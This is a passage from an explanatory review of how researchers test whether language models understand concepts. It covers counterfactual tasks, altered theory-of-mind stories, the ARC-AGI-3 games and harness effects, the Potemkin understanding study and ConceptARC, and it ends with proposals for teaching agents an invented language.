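The simplest example is addition in base 9. People normally count in base 10, which uses the digits 0 to 9. Base 9 uses only 0 to 8, so nine is written as 10. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, the right-hand column is 7 + 2, which makes nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. The next column is 2 + 6 plus the carried 1, which also makes nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1 again, giving 100.

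Converting to base 10 confirms that 27 + 62 = 100 in base 9. In base 9, 27 means two nines and seven, or 25, and 62 means six nines and two, or 56. They add up to 81, which is nine nines and so is written as 100. The remembered answer, 89, isn't a possible number in base 9, because there is no digit 9.

There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in base 10, so a language model could easily store all the sums. A model that had learnt to add in columns and carry could add in base 9 by carrying at nine instead of ten. GPT-4 got 100% of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 23.4% in base 9. When Wu and colleagues told it to think step by step, it got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9.

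GPT-4 might have missed the instruction to use base 9, so the researchers also asked it which number comes next after a given one. If the number ends in 8, the answer is different in base 9. GPT-4 got 90% of these right, so ignoring the instruction can't explain most of its wrong sums. The other tasks had similar checks. The table shows some of GPT-4's results when it worked step by step.

| Task | Usual rule | Altered rule | Check that it followed the new rule |
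|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers (base 10, then base 9) | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out what a program prints (lists numbered from 0, then from 1) | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal (knights and bishops swapped) | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Finding a note in a well-known tune (C major, then other keys) | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows (sensible premises, then false ones) | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

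In the chess task, GPT-4 could say where the knights and bishops now stood but could hardly use that knowledge to judge a move, doing little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Similarly, a pupil might be able to recite the definition of a prime number but not apply it to 91.

GPT-4 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, and models that were good at the usual version of a task tended to be better at the altered one too. Wu and colleagues think a model can combine some general skill with habits that work only under the usual rules, and they do not conclude that GPT-4 was only reciting. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the scores show what GPT-4 could do in 2023 but are weak evidence about current systems, which often work through a problem at length before answering.

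### Is the altered question simply harder?

A drop in score is evidence of memorisation only if the original and altered questions are about equally difficult. Wu and colleagues admit that nobody can guarantee this. For example, addition in base 9 might be harder than in base 10 because the sums more often run to three digits.

Their own figures help to answer the objection, because familiarity seems to have mattered more than difficulty in these tests. Without working step by step, GPT-4 got 82.3% of two-digit sums right in base 8 but only 23.4% in base 9. If longer sums were the problem, it should have done worse in base 8. Programmers use base 8 and base 16, so both are common in training text, and GPT-4 did better in both than in the rarer bases 9 and 11. When it worked step by step, it got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base 10, more than twice its score for two-digit sums in base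 9.

The objection is stronger for the tunes. A musician who knows a tune in C major may find the note in that key first and then transpose it to the new one. Wu and colleagues reply that an agent that needs this extra step may be too attached to the original key. But many people who understand a tune do the same, and a mistake in transposing would not show that they don't understand it.

People also do worse under unfamiliar rules. Anyone who has just learnt base 9 will make mistakes that they wouldn't make in base 10. Wu and colleagues suggest that people might do badly with little time but could get the answers right with enough of it. This is plausible for addition, where a careful person can check the answer by converting it to base 10, but the study didn't test people.

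Practice also helped GPT-4. When it worked step by step, one worked example raised its score in base 8 from 60.2% to 97.3%. Sixteen examples raised its score in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%. Its initial scores therefore understated what it could do. The gap between base 9 and base 10 narrowed but didn't close, and the gains were shrinking by the sixteenth example. A fairer test would give people and models the same instructions and practice, then compare how quickly each improves.

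An altered question can also be too easy. In the logic task, the researchers replaced words to make sensible premises false, so "dogs" might become "headphones". A model could change "headphones" back to "dogs" and answer the original problem from memory. Converting base 9 to base 10 is better evidence of understanding than undoing a word swap, because it requires knowing what the digits stand for in each base.

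### New numbers and new problems

A tester can change the numbers in a school arithmetic problem without changing the rules. Researchers had long compared models on GSM8K, a published collection of word problems for schoolchildren. In a typical problem, a shop might have 4 boxes of 6 pencils and sell 5 pencils, and the solver has to work out that 19 are left.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned GSM8K problems into templates with gaps for names and numbers. If a shop now has 7 boxes of 8 pencils and sells 9, the answer is 47, but a model that has only stored the original problem will still give the original answer, 19. Models generally did worse when the numbers changed, and worse again when the problem included an irrelevant detail, such as two of the pencils being shorter than the rest. A model that subtracts those two pencils may be relying on the shortcut of using every number in the question,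 which works for most school problems.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested models on GSM1k, a new collection of problems that people wrote to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly learnt the published ones. The strongest models showed little difference, so their success can't have depended much on remembering particular questions. This result is weaker evidence against shortcuts, because a shortcut that works on GSM8K should usually work on new problems of the same kind. The irrelevant pencils are a better check for shortcuts. Both papers tested models from 2024 or earlier, so their results don't measure current ones.

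### Altered stories about false beliefs

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to find out whether children understand that someone else can be wrong. In a typical story, a tin labelled "tea" contains only buttons. Ben reads the label but has never looked inside. A child who understands belief will say that Ben expects tea, even though the child knows about the buttons. This ability to keep track of what others think is called theory of mind.

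Michal Kosinski gave variations on such stories to several language models and concluded that the best model did about as well as nine-year-olds. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then changed details of Kosinski's stories so that the usual answer no longer followed. One change made the container transparent. If the tin in the example becomes a clear glass jar, Ben can see the buttons, and the label shouldn't fool him. The models failed on the changed stories, which suggests that they had learnt how these stories normally end.

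The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in later work. GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks from an existing collection and beat them on tests of irony and other indirect language, but its training data probably included those tasks. Large models also passed a harder kind of test, using stories about what one person thinks another believes, but sometimes failed when the stories were reworded.

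However, a model may fail the glass-jar story without misunderstanding belief. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story in small steps, each designed to test a different explanation for the failures. They found that models often failed because they did not infer that a person who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Such a model might answer correctly if the story added that Ben could see the buttons. It could then work out what Ben believes from what he knows, but it would lack a piece of common sense about glass.

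How much this excuses the failure depends on the scope of the claim. A model that understands belief in everyday situations should know that people believe what they see, and that they can see through glass. The failure could be set aside if the claim is only that the model can follow who has been told what. A change that looks trivial to a person can require a second skill, so one altered story isn't enough to identify what the model lacks. A series of small changes, like that of Pi and colleagues, can show which skill is missing.

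### When the alterations become training material

Once testers publish an altered question, it can end up in the training data. A current model may well have been trained on Ullman's stories and on papers about why earlier models failed on them, so a correct answer about the transparent container is weaker evidence of understanding than it was in 2023. Testers can use statistical methods to look for traces of particular questions in a model, but developers can also train it on new questions altered in the same way, without using any of the originals. For example, a simple program can produce millions of base-9 sums with their answers, and a model trained on these might do well in base 9 but still fail in base 13.

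If the tester then moved to base 13, the developer could train on that too. But a model trained on enough different bases might learn a general method of adding in any base. It would then have learnt what the test was meant to measure, and it would be odd to count its training against it. Training on a test is a problem when the model learns something narrower than the concept, and a tester can only find that out by asking questions the training didn't cover.

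This may have happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two sets of grid puzzles of the kind ConceptARC is based on. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs them, kept its official test puzzles private. But the private puzzles resembled the public ones, so a developer could have a model invent and solve more puzzles, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, few of the private ones would be unfamiliar to the model. In *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the foundation says it believes leading models were trained on data like this, by accident or on purpose.

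Its main evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation gave the model puzzles as tables of digits, without naming the test or saying which digit stood for which colour. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours those digits stand for in ARC puzzles. It had evidently seen the format many times. The private puzzles were therefore less new to it than they were supposed to be, though this doesn't show that it had seen them or couldn't work them out.

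### Unfamiliar games without instructions

The foundation responded with ARC-AGI-3, a set of short video games that its own studio designed. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win, so the player has to find out what the actions do, guess the aim and plan how to reach it. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols such as a picture of a key, and rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity, "inside" and "outside".

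To make remembered solutions useless, the designers kept 110 games private and published only 25, which are easier and cover fewer kinds of rule. They also checked that new games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as their separate solutions combined. To limit lucky wins, the designers aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they allowed some on introductory levels.

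The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and a model takes 100, the formula divides 10 by 100 and squares the result, giving 1%. (In practice, the official test stops a model at five times the human baseline.) A model that tries everything until something works will therefore score badly even when it wins. Later levels count for more and unfinished levels score nothing, so a model that finished only the first of five levels, as efficiently as the human baseline, would score about 7%.

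When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

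| Model | Harness | Score on private games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Official launch set-up | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning effort set to "none" | Provider Adapter | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, because the two models used different harnesses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that retaining reasoning and condensing the history tripled Sol's score. With these settings, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

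The Standard scores are fairer for comparing models, and the rise to 62.7% within six months is already large. The Provider Adapter score seems more informative about whether Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. A person who had to forget all her reasoning after every move, apart from a few notes, might also play badly, but that would not show that she could not understand the game. ARC Prize takes a stricter view and thinks a future system with general intelligence should manage under the Standard conditions too.

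A harness can also contain the solution. When researchers built one around three of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another public game but stayed at 0% on a further one. In such a case, much of the understanding may belong to the people who wrote the harness. The Provider Adapter is less open to this objection because it manages memory and isn't built around particular games.

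### What a pass says about understanding

Astra's result is much harder to explain by memorised answers than a good exam score would be, because the scored games were private. With the Provider Adapter, Astra (at maximum effort) used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it can't have succeeded by trying everything. Its notes recorded where objects were, what each control did and the order in which moves had to be made, as one would expect from a player who had worked out the rules.

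The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two out of ten people finished each one, not that an average person can finish them all. The human baseline for each level is the median among people who completed it. Because this excludes those who got stuck, Astra's efficiency is, if anything, more impressive.

It is harder to rule out that Astra had been trained on similar games. Developers have had the public games since March and some previews since 2025, and they could have generated many more like them. ARC Prize tries to report only systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test, but it can't inspect everything that went into a company's training. The private games were meant to differ from the public ones, so training on similar games would not alone supply their solutions. It could still have taught Astra what kinds of rule to look for, an advantage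 that the human players lacked.

Under the working definition, the result is good evidence that Astra can apply simple concepts such as "inside" or "obstacle" to new cases and work out their consequences when planning. But ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and says it isn't claiming that Astra has general intelligence. The games also contain no language, so they can't show whether an agent understands "prime" or "justice", or whether it would notice someone else misusing a word.

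A total score also can't show how an agent reacts when a concept stops working as expected. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) proposes using the ARC puzzles and games to test separately whether an agent carries a rule over to a varied task and whether it revises its ideas when new evidence contradicts them. A tester could change all the colours in a game the agent has already solved, and later give it the original game with one rule reversed. An agent that understood the game should need few extra actions after the colour change. After the rule change, it should soon notice that its old plan has stopped working, and change only the part that depended on the reversed rule.

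## Asking for both the definition of a concept and its use

A teacher who suspects that a pupil has only memorised the definition of a prime number can ask for the definition and then ask whether 91 is prime. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ran the same kind of check on language models. The models nearly always defined a concept correctly but often failed to use it. The researchers argue that exams written for people are therefore unreliable tests of a model's understanding, and they set out the conditions under which such an exam would work.

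### Why a few questions are enough for people

A short exam can test people's understanding because, like the pupils learning about primes, people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who believes the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake.

Mancoridis and colleagues call a small set of questions a keystone set if, among people, only someone who understands the concept answers all of them correctly. Suppose people misunderstood primes in only two ways: some thought that every odd number above 1 was prime, and others counted 1 as a prime. The first group would answer "Is 9 prime?" incorrectly and the second would answer "Is 1 prime?" incorrectly, so the two questions would form a keystone set. But a machine could answer both correctly and still misunderstand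 primes in a way that no person would.

| Interpretation of "prime" | Is 1 prime? | Is 9 prime? | Is 101 prime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | no | no | yes |
| Person: every odd number above 1 is prime | no | **yes** | yes |
| Person: correct, except that 1 counts as prime | **yes** | no | yes |
| Machine: stored answers up to 100, "no" to anything larger | no | no | **no** |

(Wrong answers are in bold.)

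Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function that labels each possible use of the concept as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let c be the correct interpretation, H the set of interpretations that people might have, and M the set that language models might have. A set of questions S is a keystone set if c is the only interpretation in H that answers every question in S correctly, and if removing any question would make this false. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that S is a valid test for models if M = H, meaning that models can misunderstand the concept in exactly the same ways as people.

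This condition is stronger than necessary. The test still works if a model never makes some of the human mistakes, so it is enough that no wrong interpretation in M agrees with c on all of S. The machine in the table violates even the weaker condition, because it is right about 1 and 9 but wrong about 101. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them. Each question such a model gets wrong is a potemkin.

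Nobody can list everything in M, so nobody can prove that an exam works on models in this way. Showing that it doesn't is much easier, because one model that passes the keystone questions and then misuses the concept is enough. Even then, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another random sample, but the score doesn't show that it can do anything else with the concept.

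The formal definition also doesn't allow for slips. Taken literally, it implies that a mathematician who once carelessly calls 91 prime has the wrong interpretation, although most people would say she understands primes and made a mistake.

### A rhyme scheme explained but not followed

In the first example in Mancoridis and colleagues' paper, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The first, second and fourth lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out". GPT-4o chose "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no.

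GPT-4o could define the scheme and judge the rhyme, but it didn't combine the two abilities. Mancoridis and colleagues' claim that no person would give this combination of answers seems too strong. "Soft" has much the same vowel as "frost" and "lost", and a person in a hurry might match the wrong lines. A teacher would probably try another poem before deciding that a pupil didn't understand.

GPT-4o made similar mistakes outside poetry. It explained that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, then gave an impossible length for the third side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Any number between 5 and 9 would have been right.

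### Defining, classifying, generating and editing

To measure how common such failures are, the researchers chose 32 concepts. Twelve were literary, such as the haiku. Nine came from game theory, such as the zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, which is continuing something because of what one has already put into it.

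The keystone set for each concept was a single request for a definition. Seven models each defined all 32 concepts, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct. They then looked at how well each model used the concepts it had defined correctly.

| Task | Example | Wrong answers after a correct definition | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Is this poem a haiku? | about 27% | 24–33% |
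| Generate | Write a haiku about friendship that uses the word "shield" | 40% | 23–62% |
| Edit | Fill the gap so that this poem is a haiku | 40% | 29–52% |

The paper prints the 27% error rate for classification as 0.55. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. (The proceedings version prints 0.44 in one table and 0.55 in another, but the figures for individual models average 0.55.) *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the doubling makes the results harder to interpret. The complaint is reasonable, but the post then halves all three rates and gives 20% for generating and editing. The researchers doubled only the classification rate, so the correct figure for the other two is 40%.

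Memorised answers can't have helped the models much with classifying poems, because the researchers wrote some of the literary examples themselves and took others from poetry competitions too recent to be in the training data. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples.

The examples of biases are less convincing. They came from 40 posts on a Reddit page where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists decided by majority whether each post showed a particular bias. The models misclassified 31% to 41% of these posts, compared with 9% to 27% of the game theory examples, where the right answer can be calculated. Some of the extra errors may come from debatable labels rather than a failure to understand the concept.

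A correct definition may also be too little evidence of understanding. The researchers say they might not believe a student understood the quadratic formula until she had applied it a few times. So they tried adding up to four correct classifications to the keystone set, and checked whether a model that passed would get ten more questions about the concept right. The success rate was 19% with the definition alone and 40% when four classifications were added. But a model could fail this test while making few mistakes. Even with a 91% chance of getting each question right, it would get all ten right only about 39% of the time.

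### Letting a model mark its own answers

A wrong answer may come from a consistent misconception, like the 5-8-5 haiku, or from applying a concept inconsistently. To tell these apart, the researchers asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In separate requests, they then showed each model the items it had produced and asked whether each one was an example. A model with a consistent misconception should classify each item the same way it did when producing it, even if that classification is wrong.

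GPT-4o contradicted its earlier answer in 32% of cases. The average for all nine models was 11%, and the rate for o3-mini, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, was under 2%. The paper again reports twice these figures. A low rate shows only consistency, since a model that always wrote 5-8-5 haikus and always accepted them as correct would score perfectly.

The researchers turned self-marking into an automated test that needs no experts and works for almost any concept:

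1. A model answers a question from MMLU, a large published collection of exam questions. The test continues only if the answer is right.
2. The model writes five new questions about the same concept and answers each of them.
3. It also writes a second version of each answer with a subtle error in it.
4. The researchers show the model an answer and ask whether it is correct. The model should accept the original answers and reject the altered ones.

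The models gave the wrong verdict about 31% of the time, compared with 50% for random marking. In one example, Anthropic's Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins, then wrote a question about two people at a family reunion. The father of one and the mother of the other had grandfathers who were brothers. Claude correctly answered that the two people were third cousins, but rejected this answer when marking it. The grandfathers were brothers, so their children were first cousins, their grandchildren were second cousins, and the people at the reunion were third cousins.

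Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound on the true rate of potemkins. When a model rejects its own answer, it must have made at least one mistake, since either the answer was wrong or the model was wrong to reject it, as with the cousins. But the test misses cases where a model gives a wrong answer and then accepts it.

This reasoning works for mistakes in general, but not every mistake comes from misunderstanding the concept. A model might reject its answer because it made an arithmetic error. Its instructions were also to accept an answer only if the reasoning was completely correct, so it might reject a right answer because one step was badly explained. And if it failed to put an error into an altered answer, it would be right to accept that answer, but this would still count as a mistake. The 31% is therefore better evidence that these models were unreliable than that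 they lacked the concepts.

### Testing one concept in many puzzles

A keystone set is meant to use as few questions as possible. Odouard and Mitchell took the opposite approach in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022) and proposed testing one concept in many varied items. A shortcut that works on one item is much less likely to work on all of them.

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) carried out this proposal with coloured grids. For each of 16 concepts, Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues designed ten puzzles by hand, each with three test grids, giving the 480 items that Beger and colleagues used in their experiment. One puzzle requires the solver to remove the top and bottom objects from a picture. People described this rule in a sentence, but Beger and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their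 colour, and removed the first two. This method fitted all the worked examples but failed on the test grid, so varying the grids exposed the shortcut.

*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) found that GPT-4 performed well below people on ConceptARC. By 2025, o3 had caught up with people when it received the grids as numbers. But the puzzles had been public for two years by then, so o3's training data may have included them. ConceptARC also has only ten puzzles per concept, which is too few to judge well how widely a model can apply an idea.

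Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, addressed both problems with a program that generates new puzzles by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. For example, the layout might be a hollow yellow rectangle with red squares in and around it. If the program selects the squares inside the rectangle and turns them green, the puzzle tests "inside and outside". If it selects the squares above some other object, the same layout tests "above and below".

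The researchers generated 100 puzzles for each of the 16 concepts and checked them by hand, correcting the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. Each puzzle had three worked examples and ten test grids. An independent person shown the puzzles named the intended concept 96.75% of the time.

The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It did well on "centre" (83%) and "extend to boundary" (81%), but much worse on "order" (40%), "same and different" (36%) and "count" (33%). A total score alone would not have shown these differences. The test covered only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the results don't show how the leading commercial models would do.

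Every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Qwen3.5-27B solved about 63% of the grids overall. If it had either completely grasped or completely missed each rule, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63% of the puzzles. If its success on each grid had been independent of the others, it would have done so in only about 1%. The actual figure is between 1% and 24%, so more than half of its correct grids came from puzzles where it got at least one other grid wrong.

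Partial success of this kind could mean that the model used a shortcut that worked on some grids, or that it had the right rule but sometimes failed a grid by miscopying a single square. Also asking the model to state the rule in words, as Beger and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations.

Mondorf and colleagues also looked at how models represent the puzzles internally. The models' representations grouped puzzles more by action, such as moving, recolouring or removing objects, than by concepts such as "inside". This is weak evidence that the models lack those concepts, because a person asked to sort the puzzles might also group them by action.

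### Misunderstanding the concept or failing at the task

The same uncertainty affects the Potemkin study. A model that defines a concept and then misuses it may not understand it, or may fail at something else the task requires. One game theory task was to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes, sometimes without using any number twice. (An outcome is Pareto optimal if neither player could do better without the other doing worse.) People who understand the concept might still need paper and several attempts to write such a table.

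Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory task of this kind. DeepSeek-R1 got 63% of them wrong but misclassified only 9% of the game theory examples. It could evidently recognise most of the concepts, so much of its difficulty was probably in building a table that met all the conditions. The percentages are rough because each model gave at most nine answers of this kind.

Researchers can test whether a model's errors come from missing knowledge by supplying that knowledge and seeing whether the errors disappear. *KLEAR* (2026) did this with Korean questions at three levels, which required the same knowledge but increasingly difficult applications of it. The share of three Korean models' errors that came from failing to apply knowledge rose from 37% at the first level to 77% at the third. Adding the relevant knowledge to the question removed most of the errors at the second level but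 left more at the third, and these remaining errors can't be due to a missing definition.

The gap between stating a concept and using it also depends heavily on the test. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model could say what a character in a story knew or believed 99.4% of the time. When it had to use these answers to predict or judge the character's behaviour, it was right only 27.5% of the time. On a second collection of stories, no model had a gap of more than 8.5 percentage points. The researchers closed part of the gap, but caution that this doesn't prove the models had the necessary knowledge from the start.

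Under the working definition, understanding a concept includes being able to apply it, so "it knew the concept but couldn't use it" only partly excuses a failure. The excuse is good if the model succeeds when it can work step by step, or when the tester removes conditions unrelated to the concept. If the model still fails on simple cases with the definition in front of it, its ability to recite the definition is very weak evidence that it understands the concept.

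### People who define better than they apply

The LessWrong post's main objection is that people can also recite definitions of concepts they can't use. Students memorise definitions and standard problems to get through exams, so a correct definition doesn't prove understanding even in people. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) makes the same point about exams in general, noting that someone can get a perfect score and still lack understanding. Many maths teachers will have met students who can describe a concept but not use it, and *CORE* (2025) found the same pattern in models. Models that had failed a maths exercise could usually give a correct description of the concept behind it, such as linear independence.

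Mancoridis and colleagues gave their tasks only to models. To support the claim that people would do better, they cite selected mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make, such as giving "glow" and "leather" as a near rhyme. The researchers chose these examples because they are striking, and the examples can't show how often people who define a concept correctly go on to misuse it. A proper comparison would require giving the same tasks to people who had passed the definition question. The post's author guesses that people would fail less often than the models, which is plausible but untested.

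Without that comparison, the study can't establish that the models misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do. Its more practical finding doesn't depend on people. Even when these models could define a concept, they gave wrong answers to between a quarter and two-fifths of the questions about using it, so a tester should not accept a definition as evidence that a model can use the concept.

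A model that defines a term correctly may still fail to recognise an incorrect definition of it. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on definitions that the researchers had falsified. For example, a standby element is a spare part that takes over when a failure occurs "in a primary element", and the researchers removed the quoted words, leaving it unclear what has to fail. All the models missed the problem in 69 of the falsified definitions. In some cases a model noticed the flaw while reasoning but accepted the definition anyway, perhaps because the rest of it was familiar. Noticing misuse is part of the working definition of understanding, and a tester can check for it by asking a model that has given a good definition to correct a bad one.

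### What the results say about newer models

The models in the Potemkin study are now old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of it with their successors. Some of the weaknesses it found may be gone, because models that reason before answering are now standard, and these contradicted themselves far less than GPT-4o did. But reasoning did not remove the gap between defining a concept and using it. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, was about as bad at generating examples as the related model DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't (39% wrong against 38%), and it was worse at editing them (52% against 36%). The studies of Korean questions and stories show that the gap still existed in some models in 2026, but they used different tasks, so they don't show how often newer models would fail the original ones.

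A rerun of the test would need new poems, payoff tables and stories, because Mancoridis and colleagues put their questions online and later models may have trained on them. The definitions could stay the same, since the test assumes that models can recite them. A tester could also have people answer the new questions.

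## Teaching an agent an invented language rich enough for abstract requests

A language model may have read a great deal about a concept, even if the question used to test it is new. A tester could avoid this problem by using an agent that has never read any human text. In a simulated world, a teacher would give the agent lessons in a small invented language whose words refer to things the agent can see, move and use. The teacher would then make requests that never came up in the lessons. Some would be abstract, such as "bring something that does the same job as this but looks different", and the teacher could ask the agent to defend its choice. Nobody appears to have proposed this test as a whole, but researchers have published many of its parts.

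Suppose the teacher holds up a red mug that the agent has used to carry water to a plant. The agent can choose from four other objects:

| Object | Carries water? | Looks different from the mug? |
|---|---|---|
| Second red mug | yes | no |
| Solid red block in the shape of a mug | no | no |
| Blue brick | no | yes |
| Blue bowl | yes | yes |

Only the bowl is right. If the teacher makes ten requests like this, with different objects each time, an agent that guesses has about a one in a million chance of getting them all right. An agent that understands "looks different" but not "same job" still has to guess between two objects each time, so its chance is about one in a thousand.

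### A teacher, a learner and a small world

*A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) describes a simulated "kindergarten" for a machine, called the Learner, that starts with no knowledge. The Learner moves around a grid with walls, water and objects such as a pear and a mug. A program called the Teacher sets it tasks in very simple English. The Learner has to turn these instructions into commands in a stricter language that controls the world, and it receives a reward of 1 or −1, usually only after finishing a task.

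They wanted to train useful machines, not to test understanding, but two of their standards also suit a test. A machine that has grasped addition should learn subtraction about as easily as a person with similar knowledge would. A person in the same environment should also be able to learn without unreasonable difficulty, even in an unfamiliar language. A tester can check the second standard by teaching people the invented language the same way, without translations. If they can't work out what "same job" means from the lessons, the lessons are at fault.

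The teacher has to be a program because the agent may need a huge number of lessons. Park (2020), in *A Definition and a Test for Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, points out that machines needed 200 years' worth of play to master the video game StarCraft II. Human teachers would cost too much at that rate, and nobody could repeat their lessons exactly.

Mikolov and colleagues use a simple Teacher that stores a few expected responses for each task and rewards the Learner only for an exact match. This works for "bring the pear" but not for many abstract requests, which can have good answers that nobody thought of. If there were a sponge on the shelf, the agent might bring that instead of the bowl, since a sponge can soak up water and be squeezed out over the plant. A teacher that had stored only "bowl" would mark this wrong. A better program would check whether the object can get water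 to the plant and whether it looks different from the mug.

Another weakness of the grid world is that the Learner knows it only through text. Park objects that words in such environments have no link to an agent's senses and movements. Alberts (2020), in *Not cheating on the Turing Test*, similarly distinguishes replicating human language use from mimicking it, and explores how robots might connect words with real objects, events and bodily experience. A simulated room with images and movable objects would partly meet these objections. It would not satisfy someone who thinks that understanding "mug" requires contact with real mugs, but it would be enough to support a claim about how the agent uses the word in that room.

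### Making sure the agent starts with nothing

In the 1980s, the linguist Barbara Partee described a "baby Turing test" in which a machine starts with no language and has to learn whatever language the people or machines around it speak, with no more explicit instruction than a child gets. *Controlled Language and Baby Turing Test for General Conversational Intelligence* (Kolonin, 2020) adapts the idea to develop a software assistant. The assistant uses a controlled language, which has a strictly limited grammar and vocabulary so that no word is ambiguous.

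Kolonin's test scripts first confirm that the assistant lacks a skill. One script asks for Alan Turing's date of birth, and the assistant replies that there isn't one. The script then supplies the date, asks again and checks the answer. After each change to the software, the developers rerun all the old scripts to make sure the assistant can still do everything it could before. A test of understanding should also check what the agent can do before teaching begins, because something has gone wrong if it brings the right object before anyone has taught it the word. The old tests should likewise be rerun after each change.

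The scripts themselves show little about understanding. The assistant's grammar is built in, and it can repeat a date it has just received simply by storing it. Kolonin also explains that the developers alter the program until each new script runs as expected, so the developers do much of the learning.

*Rethinking the Evaluating Framework for Natural Language Understanding in AI Systems* (Vera, Moya and Barraza, 2023) proposes stricter conditions. A human teacher instructs the machine in words, and the machine must learn to describe its surroundings without any preloaded data or algorithms. The testers block outside signals and record everything the machine does. If it succeeds, at least two other laboratories try to confirm the result before it is accepted. The ban on algorithms can't be meant literally, because a machine with no program couldn't learn anything. A workable rule is that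 no part of the agent may be derived from human language. This excludes parts that designers might borrow without thinking, such as an image recogniser trained on captions.

An invented language is useful because its designers can give it categories that English lacks, even though English would be just as new to an agent that starts with nothing. If a single word covers cups, boats and hollow logs but not plates, an agent with a borrowed image recogniser may keep expecting separate words for cups and boats. This mistake would suggest that the agent had inherited human categories. An unfamiliar vocabulary also keeps observers from reading too much into the agent's replies, which is easy to do when a machine uses a familiar word.

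Researchers have also let agents develop their own languages. In OpenAI's *Learning to communicate*, agents in a two-dimensional world invented symbols for objects, for each other and for actions such as "go to". The researchers then had to work out what the symbols meant and label them in English. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) starts with agents that have no language and minimal exposure to human text. Letting agents develop a language avoids the risk of a teacher giving away answers, but it makes misuse hard to identify, because a word's meaning comes only from how the agents use it. A taught language has a standard of correct use from the start, so a tester can check whether the agent notices misuse.

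### Does learning part of a language prove enough?

Park makes a much bolder claim for this kind of test, arguing that if an agent starts without language and learns even part of one, it is capable of human-level intelligence.

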